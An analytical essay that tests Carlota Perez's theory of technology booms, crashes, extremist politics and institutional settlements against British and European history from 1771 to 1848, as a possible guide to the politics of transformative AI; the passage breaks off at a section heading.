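# Political backlash during past technological revolutions as a guide to transformative AI

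## The claimed sequence of boom, crash, extremism and settlement

Since the late eighteenth century, a handful of technologies have changed how whole economies work: the cotton mill, the railway, cheap steel, the mass-produced car and the computer. Each made some people rich and destroyed the trades of others. Each also met backlash, meaning organized resistance to a technology or its consequences, whether by riot, strike, vote or law. Carlota Perez, a Venezuelan scholar of technology and economic development, argues that every technological revolution since 1771 has brought an investment boom, then a financial crash, then a period of angry and often extreme politics, and finally new institutions that spread the gains.

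The sequence could help predict the politics of transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If the sequence is real and AI follows it, a boom in AI investment is an early warning of political trouble and a reason to expect reform afterwards. The past is a much poorer guide if the sequence was drawn from a few hand-picked episodes.

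Perez calls the whole process a great surge, the 50 to 60 years in which a technological revolution spreads through an economy and society. In *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble*, Perez (2009) distinguishes it from the long wave, or Kondratiev wave, a cycle of about 50 years in prices or output whose existence economists still dispute. A surge is a process of adoption, and she does not expect it to show up neatly in growth statistics.

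### How a surge unfolds

A surge starts with a cluster of technologies, and Perez describes how the cluster forms in *Technological revolutions, paradigm shifts and socio-institutional change*. A radical innovation such as nylon opens a line of development that improvements to older products could not have reached. Related innovations then grow into a system with its own suppliers, trained workers and customer habits. Once homes have electricity, for instance, firms can sell them one electric appliance after another. Several systems together make a revolution when they share an input that is cheap and looks likely to stay cheap, as coal was for railways, steel for heavy engineering, oil for cars and plastics, and microchips for computing. The low price affects millions of separate decisions, so a factory manager can adopt the new technology without having a view on the revolution.

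Technological systems also run out of new products to invent. Washing machines took decades to reach most homes, while electric carving knives reached most of their likely buyers in a few years, and by then few similar appliances were left to invent. When many industries reach this stage together, profits fall and investors start looking elsewhere.

Their search begins the installation period, the first two or three decades of a surge, when finance leads, investors build new infrastructure and inequality rises. Perez (2004) argues in *Finance and technical change* that financiers lead, even though established firms know far more about making things, because they have less to lose. An established firm has money, skills and supplier networks tied up in the old technology, while a banker who backed that firm has to give up only a way of judging projects. Investment therefore shifts first, and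 the laws, schools and government offices built around the old industries change decades later.

Meanwhile some regions and trades boom and others decline. Perez (2012), in *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages*, illustrates the split with American tax data from the economists Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez. The top tenth of the population took nearly half of all income before the crashes of 1929 and 2007, compared with about a third in the 1950s and 1960s. The data fit the pattern well, but they begin in 1917 and cover only one full surge, as Perez and Murray Leach (2022) acknowledge in *Technological Revolutions*.

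Installation ends in a major technology bubble, a speculative boom in the revolution's new technologies and infrastructure rather than one driven by cheap credit. Early successes attract more capital than the available projects can use. By this stage engineers know what they can build, and investors wrongly take this to mean that profits are certain too, just as growing competition makes them less so. In 1847, at the height of Britain's railway mania, railways absorbed about 7% of national income and nearly 55% of the country's fixed investment, by the estimates Perez cites.

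Investors then stop buying shares for the dividends and buy them to resell at a higher price, so a company's earnings no longer limit its share price. In the late 1990s, according to Perez's figures, American profits outside finance were roughly flat while technology shares rose about 300% in three years. The average price on the Nasdaq passed 200 times earnings. Some railway companies of the 1840s had no profits and paid dividends to old shareholders out of new shareholders' money. Perez nevertheless thinks these bubbles are useful, because a canal or cable network becomes profitable only when it is nearly complete. Even patient investors may be unwilling to wait that long, but speculators fund the construction without meaning to.

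The crash begins the turning point, the interval of recession and political conflict between installation and deployment. During the boom, general prosperity hides the losses of those left behind. The recession exposes those losses, along with frauds that rising prices had concealed. Politicians then face anger from the majority and pressure to keep things as they are from those who did well.

On Perez's own account, the bursting of a technology bubble is not enough to produce the usual demand for strict control of finance. No such demand followed the Nasdaq collapse of 2000. The losses fell mainly on one exchange, low interest rates helped to shorten the recession, and the scandals at Enron and WorldCom were mostly about company management. For the demand to arise, the slump after the crash has to be deep enough, and it probably has to reach people who never owned the shares.

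The turning point ends with an institutional settlement, a lasting set of laws and bodies that changes who is harmed by a technology and who benefits from it. The second half of the surge, called the deployment period, then begins, with new institutions in place and the gains spreading more widely. Perez's model case is the order that Western governments built in the years around the Second World War. She lists public management of demand, recognition of trade unions, collective bargaining, social security and shorter working hours, and internationally the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the Marshall Plan. These measures curbed short-term finance and gave ordinary households the income to buy what the new factories made.

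The model does not guarantee such a good result. Perez calls each transition a point of indeterminacy and observes that Keynesian democracies, fascist states and the Soviet Union all relied on mass production.

### Five surges and their dates

The table below follows Perez's 2009 list and adds the turning points she charted in 2012 and, with Tamsin Murray Leach, in 2022. She calls the deployment period the "golden age".

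| Start and core country | Technologies | Bubble | Crash (2009 list) | Turning point (2012 chart) | Turning point (2022 chart) | "Golden age" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1771, England | Mechanization, water transport | Canal mania | 1793, England | 1793–97 | 1797–1801 | Great British Leap |
| 1829, UK | Steam, iron railways | Railway mania | 1847, Great Britain | 1848–50 | 1848–50 | Victorian Boom |
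| 1875, UK, USA and Germany | Steel, heavy engineering | London-funded railways, ports and telegraphs worldwide | 1890–93, Argentina, Australia and others | 1890–95 | 1890–95 | Belle Époque; Progressive Era in the USA |
| 1908, USA | Cars, oil, petrochemicals | Roaring twenties | 1929, USA | 1929–33 Europe, 1929–43 USA | 1929–33 Europe, 1929–43 USA | Post-war boom |
| 1971, USA | Computing, telecommunications | Internet mania, then the financial boom of the 2000s | 2000 and 2007–08, USA | 2007–? | 2000–03 and 2008–? | Not yet reached |

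Some of the differences are harmless. A turning point is an interval rather than a single event like a crash, so 1847 and 1848–50 can describe the same episode, although the text of the 2012 paper also dates the railway panic itself to 1848. The first surge is harder to reconcile, because Perez dates the canal panic to 1793 and the turning point begins in 1797, which leaves four years unexplained. Her dating of the computer age has also shifted. In a March 2019 post that the technology newsletter Stratechery reproduced, she compared the present to the 1930s.

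Scholars disagree even on the number of surges. Perez and Murray Leach compare her five with other schemes. The historian David Landes and the economist Robert Gordon each count three industrial revolutions, Klaus Schwab of the World Economic Forum counts four, and Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee divide the same centuries into two "machine ages". Perez and Murray Leach hold that nobody can judge such frameworks correct or incorrect, because each divides history to answer a different question. That seems fair about where to draw the lines between periods. It is less convincing as a defence of the claim that one kind of event regularly follows another, because dated events can contradict that claim.

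### The political claim

Perez (2021), in *Using the history of technological revolutions to understand the present*, written in early 2021 during the Covid-19 pandemic, argues that resentment among those who lost out helps populists gain support after the crash. Traditional parties split, the centre weakens and "populists at both extremes thrive". Authoritarians may take power, and anger can turn into violence or war. She names the 1840s, the 1890s and the 1930s as such times, and includes the present. Historically, business and society then reached a bargain, and a long period of prosperity followed.

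She leaves the 1790s off the list, though they should be on it if the sequence has held since the first surge. Her political claim, as she states it, therefore covers three completed cases, not four.

The order of events is also less clear than the summary suggests. In one passage of the 2021 essay, the crash comes first and populism grows out of the recession. In another, installation destroys jobs and regions, leaders exploit the anger, and the accumulated tensions lead to the crash. Both could be partly true, since people who lose their livelihoods during a boom may be angry before any recession. But the order affects what warning to expect. If the crash comes first, political calm during a boom is little evidence of what politics will be like later, whereas if populism comes first, politics should worsen before the market falls.

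Populism also differs from extremism. Populist politics sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite, and may or may not be extremist. Extremist parties or movements reject the existing constitutional order or seek to exclude groups from it, including by violence. Perez tends to conflate the two, as does much of the commentary on her. The examples in Prospect's *Carlota Perez and the economics of hope* (2021) are Chartism, the British working-class campaign for the vote; American populism at the turn of the century; and the extreme politics of the 1930s. A petition for the vote and a fascist party are both signs of discontent, but they threaten a state in very different ways.

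The claimed political pattern rests on less research than the economic model. In a letter from late 2015, later published in Perez (2017), *The Social Shaping of Technological Revolutions*, Perez says that she has mostly studied technology and the economy, and asks whether politics also shifts with each revolution. She leaves most of her questions open, writing that she is "daunted by the complexity of the research" needed to answer them, which she thought would require political and social historians. When she published the letter, she added that she and others had been predicting a rise in populist politics for over a decade. According to her website, as of August 2025 her next book was about the turning point, including rising populism.

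### Three claims and how to judge them

The model contains three claims that can be tested against history: a technology crash occurs, extremist politics follows the crash, and a settlement follows the extremism. Perez might object to reading the model this literally. In 2009 she warned that the sequence is "not to be interpreted mechanically", and in 2004 she asked only that readers find it a useful tool for exploring history. But a sequence that can be adjusted to fit any case offers no guidance about the next one, so the rules below are deliberately rigid.

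| Claim | What counts as a hit | When it must happen |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Securities tied to the surge's new technology or infrastructure collapse in the core country after a speculative boom | 15 to 30 years after the start year |
| Extremism | In the core country, an extremist party or movement enters national government or wins a tenth of the national vote; where most adults cannot vote, it grows large enough that the government answers with troops or emergency laws | It begins, or clearly grows, within 10 years after the crash |
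| Settlement | The core country adopts national laws or bodies that shift a technology's costs or gains, and they are still in force 10 years later | Within 20 years after the crash |

An extremist surge or a reform is a partial hit if it follows the crash but happens either in the wrong country or outside the time limit. It is a miss if it fails both tests or comes before the crash. The crash itself is a partial hit if it happens in the wrong country or outside the time limit, but not both. A technological surge shows the full sequence only if the crash, extremism and settlement are all hits and occur in that order in one country.

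The numbers are based on Perez's where possible, but they are partly judgement calls. In her table, the crash comes between 15 years (steel) and 29 years (computing) after the surge starts. Her completed turning points last between two and 14 years, so ten years is a reasonable allowance for extremism. Deployment lasts two or three decades, so a settlement that takes more than 20 years comes too late to explain most of it.

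The rule that the whole sequence must occur in one country matters most. Without it, the third surge could seem to fit by combining a crash in Argentina, a protest party on the American plains and a welfare law in Germany. The German law also came too early in the sequence, since Perez and Murray Leach place Bismarck's pioneering social insurance in the 1880s, before the turning point. The rule makes the fourth surge harder to fit, because its core country was the United States but fascists took power in Europe. If a country outside the core went through the complete sequence, that should be noted separately, but parts of its history cannot fill gaps in another country's.

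A movement counts as extremist only if it aims to abolish the constitutional order, override it by force, or shut a group out of it. Demanding constitutional amendments by lawful means is not enough. Populism and other backlash are worth recording, but neither counts as a hit alone. Extremist surges in the core country outside the ten-year window are also worth recording but don't count as hits. If they are as common before crashes as after them, a hit inside the window is weak evidence for the claimed sequence.

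Finding a crash where the sequence predicts one is weak evidence for the sequence, because Perez chose her start years and bubbles knowing what happened next. A crash may also have very different political effects if it becomes a systemic financial crisis, in which much of a country's banking system fails, suffers runs or needs rescue. The crash of 2000 ruined shareholders without causing such a crisis, and it was followed by political quiet.

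The ten-year window starts in the crash year given in the 2009 list. Where that list gives a range, the window starts with the core country's own crash within the range. The two crashes of the computer age each get a separate window. If another of Perez's published dates would change a verdict, the verdict is only as certain as the date. For example, in the first surge, a window starting with the canal panic of 1793 ends in 1803, eight years before the Luddites began breaking machines in 1811, but one starting in 1801, the end of the turning point in the 2022 chart, just reaches them.

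## Cotton mills, canals and machine-breaking, 1771 to 1832

In 1771, the start of Perez's first surge, Richard Arkwright opened a water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in Derbyshire. Over the next sixty years England had a canal mania, a banking panic, two large waves of machine-breaking and a reform of Parliament. These events resemble the stages of the claimed sequence, but they came much further apart than the model allows.

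### The canal mania and the panic of 1793

Factories and growing towns needed coal, which was expensive to carry by road. The Duke of Bridgewater had shown in the 1760s that a canal could carry it at a profit. But canals took so much capital to build that investors started only 25 more in the next thirty years, according to Narron and Skeie on the New York Federal Reserve's economics blog. Speculators then arrived, and Parliament approved one new canal in 1790, six in 1791, seven in 1792 and 21 in 1793. Only people present in the church at Stony Stratford could subscribe to shares in the Grand Junction Canal.

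The boom ended early in 1793, just as Britain went to war with revolutionary France. About 100 of England's 400 country banks failed, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, and the panic spread as far as Glasgow. Failures on that scale amount to a systemic financial crisis.

The war makes it hard to tell how much the canals contributed to the crisis of 1793. Investors had put money into canals, mills and machinery and could not quickly get it back. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, this drained the banks' reserves and made 1793 a forerunner of the later railway crisis. But *The Industrial Revolution* also treats the outbreak of war as a sudden check on several years of rapid growth.

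### Radicals and Luddites

The French Revolution influenced the politics of the 1790s more than canal shares did. Artisans inspired by it had formed societies to demand the vote before the panic of 1793. The best known, the London Corresponding Society, dates from 1792. The government suspended habeas corpus in 1794, restricted large public meetings in 1795 and banned the main societies in 1799. Yet the societies mostly petitioned lawfully for reform, which was not extremism, despite the government's harsh response.

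The United Irishmen did reject the constitutional order, and in 1798 they rose in arms to set up an independent republic. The army crushed them. But Ireland was not the core country of the technological surge, and the rebels' grievances concerned British rule, religion and land.

Large-scale backlash against machines came in 1811, 18 years after the panic, when framework knitters in Nottinghamshire began breaking the frames of employers who cut their pay or used the frames to make cheap, inferior stockings. They claimed to follow a mythical General Ludd. The stocking frame was two centuries old, so the knitters were objecting to how employers used it. In Yorkshire, by contrast, skilled cloth finishers attacked shearing frames that could replace them, and in Lancashire crowds attacked factories with power looms.

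Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in March 1812, although Lord Byron spoke against the bill. The government also sent thousands of soldiers to the affected counties. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York. Attacks continued on a smaller scale until 1816.

A trade slump explains the timing of the Luddite attacks better than the canal panic does. Some merchants imported heavily in 1809 and 1810 because prices in England were high, while others speculated on trade with South America. The Baltic then suddenly closed to British trade, setting off a collapse that, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, was extraordinarily severe. The attacks began within about a year.

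### Engels' pause

The Luddite attacks fall in Perez's first golden age, but the wage figures show little sign that gains from the new technology were spreading.

In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named the period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described the misery of English workers amid rising output. By Allen's figures, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, the real wage grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%.

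Real wages grew by 0.39% a year between 1760 and 1800. The worst period for workers was from 1800 to 1830, when real wages did not grow at all, although output per worker grew by 0.63% a year. On these figures, workers gained more during the installation period than in the golden age, the opposite of what the model predicts.

Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. New inventions made it profitable to build mills and machines, and the rate of profit rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Owners reinvested much of their profits, but it took them decades to build all the equipment that the new methods required, and until then capital stayed scarce and earned high returns. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% to around half, while capital's share rose from 20% to over 40%. Investment caught up around mid-century,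 and wages began to rise with output. Other economists blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain. Allen accepts that these mattered to some degree, but his model reproduces the pause without them.

Economic historians disagree about nearly every number here. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, calculates that Allen's method should have given a 39% rise in output per worker, and newer data give 38%. The wage figure is even less certain. Using Allen's cost-of-living index raises the 12% to 18%, while Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate 35% and Gregory Clark 46.5%. If Clark is right, there was no pause. Allen finds Clark's series unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the two higher estimates.

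The main objection from Crafts concerns prices. Labour's share of national income is the wage divided by output per worker:

labour's share = (w/p) ÷ (Y/L)

Here w is the money wage, p the price of everything the economy produces, Y real output and L the number of workers. Allen adjusted wages by the cost of living instead of p, because good figures for p did not yet exist. The cost of living and p diverged because Britain's exports, above all cotton cloth, were getting cheaper relative to what workers bought. With p in the formula, labour's share rises slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas in Allen's calculation it falls to 44.4%. The share going to profits still rose, but at the expense of landowners.

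Pay adjusted for the cost of living is the better measure for predicting unrest, since a hungry worker cares about the price of bread and not the price of exported cloth. Crafts finds that pay lagged slightly behind output on that measure too, by 0.13 percentage points a year before 1800 and 0.16 between 1800 and 1830. Crafts is struck more by how little there was to share, as output per worker rose by only about 16% in the fifty years to 1820. Whether capitalists took most of the gains or the gains were slight, most workers would have benefited little by 1820.

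### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

National averages also don't show the losses of particular groups, and few lost as much as the farm labourers of southern England. Many of them earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, or beating grain from its husks with a hand-held flail. Horse-driven threshing machines raised output per worker about fivefold, and water-driven ones about tenfold. After 1810 the machines became cheaper and more reliable, and farmers bought more of them.

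In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot, and the riots spread across much of England. Rioters burned barns and hayricks, demanded higher wages and attacked 514 threshing machines by the end of the year. Farmers received threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". By 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, the largest wave of unrest in English history. The army put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

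Historians had long blamed the Swing riots on threshing machines, a poor harvest, Irish immigration, an overstretched system of poor relief and the enclosure of common land. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tried to isolate the effect of the machines. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, published between 1800 and July 1830, for the words "threshing machine" and found 549 advertisements, either for farms that came with a machine or from manufacturers listing their customers. They added the machines mentioned in official farm surveys and compared the result with a catalogue of riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one.

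That comparison could understate the effect if farmers avoided machines where they expected trouble, or overstate it if some unknown local condition encouraged both machines and riots.

Caprettini and Voth used soil type to test whether threshing machines caused riots. Early machines could thresh only wheat profitably, and English farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soils, because heavy clay held water and was hard to work. Soil type therefore affected how many machines a parish had, but it should not have affected riots in any other way. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with none, and about half as many riots. The heavy-soil parishes had not been calmer before 1830, and the two groups had similar occupations, population density and spending on the poor.

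From these differences, Caprettini and Voth estimate that each extra machine caused 6.4 to 6.6 more riots between 1830 and 1832, compared with fewer than 0.4 in a simple regression. The larger estimate is too high to take literally because the newspapers missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned machines in only 36 of those, so each recorded machine represents several real ones. If newspapers caught one machine in nine everywhere, each real machine would have caused about 0.7 extra riots. That correction is rough, but the evidence that machines caused riots does not depend on it.

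Machines caused less unrest where labourers could find other work. In the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing centre, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers had once kept a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive, since the soil method works poorly in the smaller samples.

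The riots may also have slowed mechanization. A 2017 draft of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas, but the published article leaves out that claim.

### From the riots to the Reform Act

The rioters had no vote, no union and no clear political programme, but they rioted just as Parliament was about to consider its own reform. At most 3% of the English population could vote. Apart from London and Liverpool, the large, growing cities had no MPs of their own, while Dunwich, a port that had mostly fallen into the sea, had two. In November 1830 the Whigs, a party led by aristocrats who favoured limited reform, formed a government under Earl Grey. Their bill passed its second reading in the House of Commons on 22 March 1831 by 302 votes to 301. Grey wanted a safer majority and asked for an election, which became in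 effect a referendum on the bill.

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether the riots influenced that election. They compared the number of Swing riots within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies with the share of its seats won by reformers, meaning Whigs and their Radical allies. They controlled for each constituency's 1826 result, occupations, economy and control by patrons. Each additional riot nearby raised the reformers' share by 0.47 percentage points. The reformers' average share rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831, and the estimate implies that the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1%. Aidt and Franck describe this as about half of the increase, but it is closer to two-fifths.

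They also used the way the riots spread. Rioting started around Sevenoaks in Kent and moved along the main roads, so travel time from Sevenoaks helps predict how many riots a constituency had. This method gives an effect about five times as large, enough to account for the whole swing to the reformers. But the estimate is less reliable, because places near Kent have much else in common. When Aidt and Franck add latitude and longitude, travel time becomes a weak predictor of riots, although the estimated effect of the riots remains statistically significant.

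Their checks on other elections are more convincing. The number of nearby riots does not predict the results of 1826, 1830 or 1835, as it would if riots had broken out in places that already favoured the Whigs. Riots 50 to 75 km away had no detectable effect either. Voters seem to have responded to violence they saw or heard about from neighbours.

Members of parliament responded instead to peaceful campaigning and self-interest. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, studied the 466 English members who voted on the bill on 22 March. Rural violence in a member's county had no measurable effect on his vote. Urban violence had an effect when considered alone, but not a significant one after they accounted for peaceful campaigning. Petitions from a member's constituency made him more likely to support the bill. So did reform meetings and demonstrations in his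 county, by about 2.5 percentage points for every 10,000 participants. The bill also created many new county seats, and members who already sat for counties were 27 percentage points more likely than others to vote for it.

The two findings are compatible. Many MPs spent the winter in London, as Aidt and Franck point out, while the typical voter lived in or near a market town surrounded by farms. The riots could therefore frighten voters without much affecting the MPs they had already elected.

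The House of Lords rejected the bill in the autumn of 1831. When Grey resigned over the deadlock the following May, riots broke out in industrial towns, and the king promised to create enough new peers to pass it. The Reform Act became law on 7 June 1832. It moved seats from decayed boroughs to the industrial cities and the counties. It also raised the electorate from 2–3% to 4–6% of the English population, but farm labourers still could not vote.

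Aidt and Franck think the 1831 election supports the theory that elites share power when they fear revolt, but they do not attribute the reform entirely to the riots. The Whig leaders had wanted reform before the riots, and the election was only one of five hurdles the bill had to clear. They think Parliament would have reformed itself eventually without the riots, but not in 1832.

### How the first surge scores

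| Claim | Closest event | Timing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Canal mania and panic of 1793 | 22 years after the start of the surge | Hit |
| Extremism | Irish rising of 1798 | 5 years after the crash | Partial hit: wrong country |
| Settlement | Reform Act of 1832 | 39 years after the crash | Partial hit: too late |

Scoring extremism as a partial hit is generous, because only the date connects the Irish rising to the canal panic. The Luddites and the Swing rioters are better evidence of anger about technology, but most of them wanted higher pay or fewer machines, not a new constitution, so they count as backlash rather than extremism. Even if the Luddites counted as extremists, they would be a full hit only if the window started in 1801.

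The Reform Act came late, and it is also doubtful as a settlement. It gave political power to the towns and classes that had gained from industry, but gave nothing directly to the workers who had lost. It arguably made later economic reforms possible, including the repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846. Within the 20-year limit, Parliament's main attempt to protect workers from the new mills was an 1802 law limiting the hours of apprentices, which magistrates rarely enforced. Parliament responded to the Luddites by making machine-breaking punishable by death.

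The order of events is a more serious problem for the model than any one verdict. The Luddite attacks came in the middle of the golden age, and the Swing riots and the Reform Act came after the second surge had started. One defence of the model is that mechanization reached farming late, so its victims there rebelled late, which is probably true of the Swing riots. But this means that a technology's spread in the deployment period can cause as much unrest as its arrival, while in the model, conflict is supposed to ease during deployment.

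Ordinary slumps may explain the timing better. Trade collapsed in 1810, just before the Luddites, and another panic came in 1825, five years before the Captain Swing riots. Scott's *Policing the First Global Financial Crisis* reports that more than a tenth of England's country banks failed during or soon after the second panic. Olmstead-Rumsey's *Country Banks and the Panic of 1825* compares towns with different exposure to the crisis and finds that the bank failures bankrupted many ordinary businesses. Neither slump appears in Perez's table, and in both cases speculators had been betting on South America more than on British machinery. The five-year gap is too long to blame the Swing riots mainly on the 1825 panic, but the 1810 collapse is much more closely linked to the Luddites.

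## Railways, Chartism and the revolutions of 1848

Perez starts the second surge in 1829, a year before the first modern railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester. This surge seems to fit the claimed sequence far better than the age of cotton and canals, except that Britain, where the railway mania took place, had no revolution. Railway shares boomed and collapsed in the 1840s, and a banking panic came in October 1847. Within five months crowds had overthrown the king of France and won concessions from rulers across Germany, Austria and Italy.

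### Shares bought in instalments

Railway companies needed an act of Parliament before they could force landowners to sell, so the acts show how fast the railway mania grew. Parliament authorised 91 miles of line in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010). Private investors, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters, supplied almost all the money.

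Most of the new companies let buyers pay for their shares in instalments. According to *Leveraging the British Railway Mania* (Campbell 2010), buyers paid a deposit averaging less than 10% of the full price and agreed to pay the rest when the company called for it during construction. If a £50 share required a £5 deposit and the value of a fully paid share rose to £55, the part-paid share was worth about £10, so a 10% price rise doubled the owner's money. If the value fell to £45, the owner lost the deposit and still owed £45.

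The small deposits hid how much investors had promised to pay. At the peak, nearly 200 new railways had shares on the market, but the deposits would have covered the full cost of only about 20. Share prices doubled in under three years, then began to fall in the second half of 1845. They fell by 18% in six weeks that autumn and kept falling as companies called for the rest of the money. Construction therefore peaked long after the share boom had ended. Investors spent about £44 million on railways in 1847, when the national government's budget was about £50 million.

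By the end of 1849 the best-known index of railway shares had lost 64% of its 1845 value. Many histories blame fraud, especially by George Hudson, the "Railway King", but Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, blames bad forecasts. Promoters had predicted that new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year. Most cost 50 to 100% more and brought in £1,000 to £1,500.

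The network still roughly tripled between 1844 and 1850, which might seem to support Perez's view that technology bubbles are useful. Quinn and Turner (2020) disagree in *Democratising Speculation*, calling the mania a deeply inefficient way to build a national network. Campbell compared railway shares with others and argued that no bubble caused the rise and fall in prices. That seems hard to reconcile with the number of new schemes, which The Times put at 1,238 in 1845 alone.

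### The failed harvest and the panic of 1847

The banking panic had at least as much to do with food as with railways. Narron and Morgan (2015) describe the sequence of events on the New York Fed's economics blog. Harvests failed in England and Ireland in 1846, and merchants paid for imported food with gold from the Bank of England. The Bank Charter Act of 1844 required the Bank to back any new notes with gold or government debt, so it raised interest rates and restricted lending as its gold ran down. Merchants had also agreed to buy grain at high prices for later delivery. When a good harvest looked likely in the summer of 1847, prices collapsed and more than 50 corn merchants failed.

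The panic was worst in the "Week of Terror" of 17 to 23 October. The Royal Bank of Liverpool closed, three other banks followed, and the Bank of England's reserve fell below £2 million, from £8 million in January. The following Monday the government allowed the Bank to issue notes not backed by gold, and the panic eased.

Historians disagree about whether the crisis of 1847 was a systemic financial crisis, and it was at most a borderline case. Kenny, Lennard and Turner (2020), in *The macroeconomic effects of banking crises*, include it among eight national banking crises between 1750 and 1938. To qualify, a year needed bank runs in more than one place, failures in counties that did not border each other, and losses of bank capital among the worst tenth of all years. With a cutoff of the worst twentieth, 1847 no longer qualifies. Turner, in *Banking in Crisis*, recognises only two major British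 banking crises in two centuries, those of 1825–26 and 2007–08.

The railway losses also fell mainly on the middle and upper classes. Labourers may have benefited from the instalment system, because companies kept calling on shareholders for money to finish half-built lines that would otherwise earn nothing. In 1850, although shareholders were in despair, railway investment was still higher than in any year before 1845. Some economic historians think this spending steadied the British economy in late 1847.

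### Chartism began before the mania

Chartism took its name from the People's Charter of 1838, which demanded votes for all men, a secret ballot and other reforms of Parliament. The Reform Act of 1832 had left most workers without a vote. Handloom weavers, who were losing their trade to power looms, were among the movement's strongest supporters.

Chartist unrest began years before the railway crash, so the crash cannot have started it. Chartists presented their first national petition in 1839, with about 1.3 million signatures, and the House of Commons refused to consider it. That November several thousand Chartists, many of them armed, marched on Newport in Wales, where soldiers killed about 20. A second petition in 1842 had more than 3 million signatures, and strikes spread through the industrial districts that summer. All of this happened before the railway mania began in 1843, but it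 coincided with hard times, including a national banking crisis that Kenny and colleagues date to 1840–41.

News of revolution in Paris revived Chartism in 1848. When Chartists gathered on Kennington Common in London on 10 April to deliver a third petition, the government brought in troops and enrolled tens of thousands of special constables. The meeting ended peacefully. Clerks at the House of Commons counted fewer than 2 million signatures, though the organisers had claimed 5.7 million. Police arrested small groups of conspirators that summer, and the movement never recovered.

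Chartism fits better with Perez's other account, in which anger builds before the crash. An earlier railway boom ended in a fall in share prices in 1837, two years before the first petition, but this is weak support for the crash-first account. The fall came only eight years after the surge began, which is too early for Perez's model. *This time is different* (Odlyzko 2010) also shows that the boom, though wildly speculative, was profitable for its investors.

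### Why revolution broke out where it did

The European revolutions began in Sicily in January 1848. Parisians drove out King Louis-Philippe in February, and by the end of March crowds had risen in Vienna, Berlin, Budapest and Milan. In most places, armies had restored the old order by the end of 1849.

Berger and Spoerer (2001), in *Economic Crises and the European Revolutions of 1848*, tested whether food prices explain which countries had revolutions. Poor families spent two-thirds to three-quarters of their income on food, mostly grain and potatoes. A family could prepare for the usual ups and downs but not for an exceptional rise. For each of 27 countries, Berger and Spoerer therefore used the previous five years' grain prices to predict the next year's, and updated the prediction every year. They counted a price as a shock when

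(actual price − predicted price) ÷ standard error > 2

where the standard error measures how far such predictions usually miss. A country had a revolution, by their definition, if it saw widespread violence aimed at changing the political system, or if its rulers quickly made major constitutional reforms to prevent such violence.

Of the 21 countries that had revolutions, all but Denmark had suffered a grain-price shock between 1845 and 1847. Of the six without revolutions, only Norway had suffered one.

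Grain prices had fallen again by early 1848, so Berger and Spoerer also had to explain the delay between the price rise and the revolutions. They argue that families who paid more for bread bought less cloth and other goods, which led to an industrial slump a year later. By their more cautious estimate, higher grain prices account for about a third of the fall in Prussian textile output in 1848 and nearly a quarter of the fall in French manufacturing.

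England largely escaped both shocks. Wheat prices there peaked at 17% above their 1838–45 average, compared with 59% in France and 55% in Prussia. England's rise was smaller perhaps partly because Parliament had eased the Corn Laws in 1842 and repealed them in 1846. Manufacturing grew by about 4% in England in 1848 and shrank by 11% in France. England and the Netherlands also spent far more per person on poor relief than other countries.

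The result is less solid than 25 matches out of 27 suggests. England's score was 1.81, so with a threshold of 1.8 instead of 2 it would have counted as having a shock but no revolution. Six of the 21 revolutions were reforms made to avoid violence, as in Belgium and the Netherlands. If only violent revolutions count, the number of matches falls to 21. The cases are also not independent. Eleven were German states and four were Habsburg lands. Their grain markets and politics were connected, so unrest could easily spread between them.

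By the late 1990s, most new books on 1848 stressed liberal and democratic ideas and outdated institutions, and many barely mentioned the economic crisis. Berger and Spoerer reply that ideas cannot explain why so many countries had upheavals at once, or why others stayed calm. But as the blogger Bengtsson (2014) notes, they never define the "ideas" explanations they reject. They also didn't measure the spread of ideas, so they cannot show that ideas mattered less than bread prices. They did test the effect of government repression, and found that it made violence more likely but not upheaval in general.

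Hunger cannot be the whole explanation, because a similar rise in food prices in 1854–55 led to neither famine nor unrest. *The Food Riot as a Form of Political Conflict in France* reports that French food riots continued for more than a century after the last deadly famines, and attributes their importance to large political and economic changes. Berger and Spoerer accept that revolutionary ideas were probably necessary. In their account, the economic crisis drew crowds to the agitators' programme.

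Neither side of this debate gives railway speculation much of a role. On the Continent, the food crisis seems to have hurt the railways rather than the reverse. The French government cancelled railway projects because the food crisis had used up public money, and German companies cut back as their profits fell. The panic in London may have made credit scarcer elsewhere, but then Britain, at the centre of the panic, should have been among the worst affected.

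### Reforms before and after the crash

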